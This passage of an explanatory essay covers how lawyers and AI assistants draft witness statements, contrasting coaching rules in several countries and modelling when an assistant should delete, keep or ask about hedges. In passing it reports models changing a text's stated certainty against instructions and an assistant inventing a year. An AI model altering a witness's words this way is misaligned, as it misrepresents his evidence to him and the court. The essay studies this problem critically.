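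Training slides from the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island (2017) put more emphasis on caution. They quote Joseph Piorkowski's advice that lawyers should take "the utmost caution" when they recommend changes of wording, and a nineteenth-century New York court on the lawyer's duty "to extract the facts from the witness, not pour them into him". The court's warning applies more directly to the year the assistant invented than to the hedges it left out, but a drafter can also misrepresent a witness by omission.

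### England and Australia

English barristers work under a tighter rule. Flowers quotes the barrister Michael Hill, who explained in 1994 that barristers could not prepare witnesses because a witness may replace his own recollection with the advocate's view of events. By contrast, the American *Restatement* allows lawyers to rehearse testimony. According to New York Legal Ethics' *England & U.S.*, some barristers are so worried about the English rules that they dismiss all witness preparation as coaching.

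The ban alone would not ensure that a witness's hedge survives drafting, because solicitors in England usually draft the statement. Practice Direction 57AC goes further in the business courts by restricting leading questions. An American lawyer might be allowed to propose "Is it fair to say Tom was present?", but an English solicitor who did so on a disputed point in those courts would be asking a leading question.

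Australian lawyers may not coach witnesses either, but Steele says they have a duty to question and test a witness's account, including by pointing out inconsistencies. He thinks this testing can distort memory even when everyone follows the rules. Commercial witnesses often have only vague and fragmentary memories of a negotiation, and lawyers use documents and prompts to turn these into a coherent story. He says practitioners see this as turning dross into gold, and he does not expect them to give it up willingly.

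Steele doubts that stricter rules on questioning would work. A lawyer has to decide whether to use a witness, and can't test an account without asking some leading questions. Small cues also matter more than most lawyers realise. In the experiment he cites, people who had watched a film of a traffic accident estimated the cars' speed about 25% higher when the question used "smashed into" instead of "contacted". Trained interviewers make such mistakes too. A 1995 study of British police interviews found that about one question in six was suggestive.

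He would rather let courts see how a statement was produced, by limiting the privilege that covers lawyers' discussions with witnesses who are not parties to the case. This would help with Tom's statement but not with the worker's, because the worker is a party. It would also remove a protection that lets lawyers investigate freely. But the reason for his proposal applies to hedges generally, because a judge who could compare the first account with the final draft would not need to trust the drafter's judgment about which doubts were real.

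### What is different for an assistant

In the United States, a drafter may suggest words to a witness, on the assumption that the drafter has talked to him and knows what he means. An AI assistant may have only three typed sentences. A solicitor who hears "I think... yes, I think Tom was there" can notice a long pause or a shrug and ask a spontaneous follow-up question. From the typed words alone, the assistant can't tell whether the witness is unsure or says "I think" in every sentence.

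An instruction to "make this stronger" might mean that the worker wants better organisation, more detail, more formal language or a firmer tone. The assistant can do much of this without changing his stated certainty. It can begin with what he is sure of, that he told Dana about the brakes, and ask what else he remembers about the conversation. If he says he recalls Tom holding an inspection sheet, adding that detail makes the sentence about Tom more convincing because it contains more evidence. Deleting "I'm pretty sure" would also make the sentence more convincing, but it would add no evidence.

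An AI assistant also has no law licence, so courts cannot disbar it as they did the lawyers in the ABA opinion who coached witnesses to lie. A lawyer who files an AI draft still has professional duties, because a rule on non-lawyer helpers, cited by Clifford Law Offices, requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to keep their consultants' conduct within the limits that apply to lawyers. But when the worker uses a chatbot by himself, a lawyer may never see his first message.

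On the other hand, the assistant has an exact copy of what the witness typed, which an interviewer's notes may not provide. It can check every hedge against the draft in seconds, and it earns no fee that depends on the result. But a model that always deletes "I think" affects every witness who relies on it, while a solicitor who does the same affects only her own clients.

### What developers have published

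Two developers have published general guidance on how their models should interpret requests. Anthropic's constitution (January 2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave, says the model should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. In one of its examples, a person who wants help with the flow of an essay probably does not want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would go too far. It also says the model should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

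The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. When a request is unclear, a model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking the user.

These rules are general, so applying them to a witness's doubts requires an inference. If the worker's level of certainty is part of the content, then deleting "I'm pretty sure" in response to "make this flow better" is a substantive edit that he did not ask for. A wrong assumption about Tom could also damage his credibility, while answering a question would take him only a few seconds. Published guidance describes how models should behave, but in experiments by Belem and colleagues, models from both companies often changed how certain a text sounded, even when the researchers told them to preserve it.

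### Guessing, asking or leaving the hedge

When an assistant finds a hedge, it can guess that the hedge is filler and delete it, ask the witness, or leave it in. Let *p* be the chance that the hedge expresses a real doubt, *L* the harm done by deleting a real doubt, and *K* the harm done by keeping an empty hedge. Deleting the hedge has an expected harm of *pL*, and leaving it in has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*K*. Deleting is better than leaving it in only if *p* is less than *K*/(*K* + *L*).

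Suppose deleting a real doubt is four times as harmful as keeping an empty hedge, so that *K* is 1 and *L* is 4. The assistant should then delete a hedge without asking only if the chance of real doubt is below 20%. The table gives the expected harm for two of the worker's sentences, using invented values of *p*.

| Sentence | Chance of real doubt | Delete | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think I should mention that I've been there nine years" | 2% | 0.08 | 0.98 |
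| "I'm pretty sure Tom was there" | 70% | 2.8 | 0.3 |

The assistant can safely delete the first hedge. Leaving the second in is much better than deleting it, and asking the worker about it is better still if the question causes less than 0.3 units of harm and the worker answers accurately. A question in a chat will often cause less harm than that. The four-to-one ratio is a value judgment that can't be settled by experiment. Someone more worried that habitual hedges make witnesses less credible would choose a lower ratio, and the assistant could then delete more of them.

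Guessing whether a hedge expresses real doubt is least reliable for witnesses who habitually speak tentatively, and they most need the assistant to get it right. Treating their hedges as habit might delete a witness's one real doubt, while treating every hedge as doubt would leave him sounding unsure of his own job. Asking the witness avoids both errors, so it is the best answer to the concern that courts undervalue people who speak this way.

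A worker who is asked about each hedge separately may start answering "yes, fine" every time, so the assistant could ask only about details the other side might dispute, such as dates, who was present and what people said. It also has to phrase its questions neutrally. "You're sure about Tom, aren't you?" invites the worker to agree. Steele warns that even "how emphatic was he?" can influence a witness, because it suggests that the person was emphatic. "How sure are you?" may not be fully neutral for the same reason, so the assistant could first ask "What do you remember about who was there?" and ask about certainty afterwards.

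Sometimes nobody is available to say how certain the witness is, for instance when software turns a recorded interview into a statement after he has gone home. Leaving the hedge in is then the better default, partly because a mistake is easier to correct. A witness reviewing the draft can see an unnecessary "I think" and strike it out, but he will find no sign of a necessary one that the software deleted.

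The assistant also needs to ask a question when the worker says "take out the maybes", because he might mean his verbal habits or his doubts. It could delete the hedges that are clearly filler and ask whether he is certain about the month and about Tom. If he says he is, a sentence without hedges reports his evidence correctly. If he says "not completely, but it sounds weak", the assistant can offer to describe exactly what he remembers of Tom, or to leave Tom out if doing so would not mislead the court.

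The witness might still insist on "Tom was present". Under the District of Columbia's standard, a lawyer who had heard that answer could not write the sentence, because the lawyer would know it was misleading. An assistant following the same standard would decline to write it, explain why, and finish the rest of the statement. The witness could still delete the three-word hedge himself, but he would do so knowingly, after a warning. If an assistant removes the hedge without telling him, he may never learn that he has sworn to more than he remembers.
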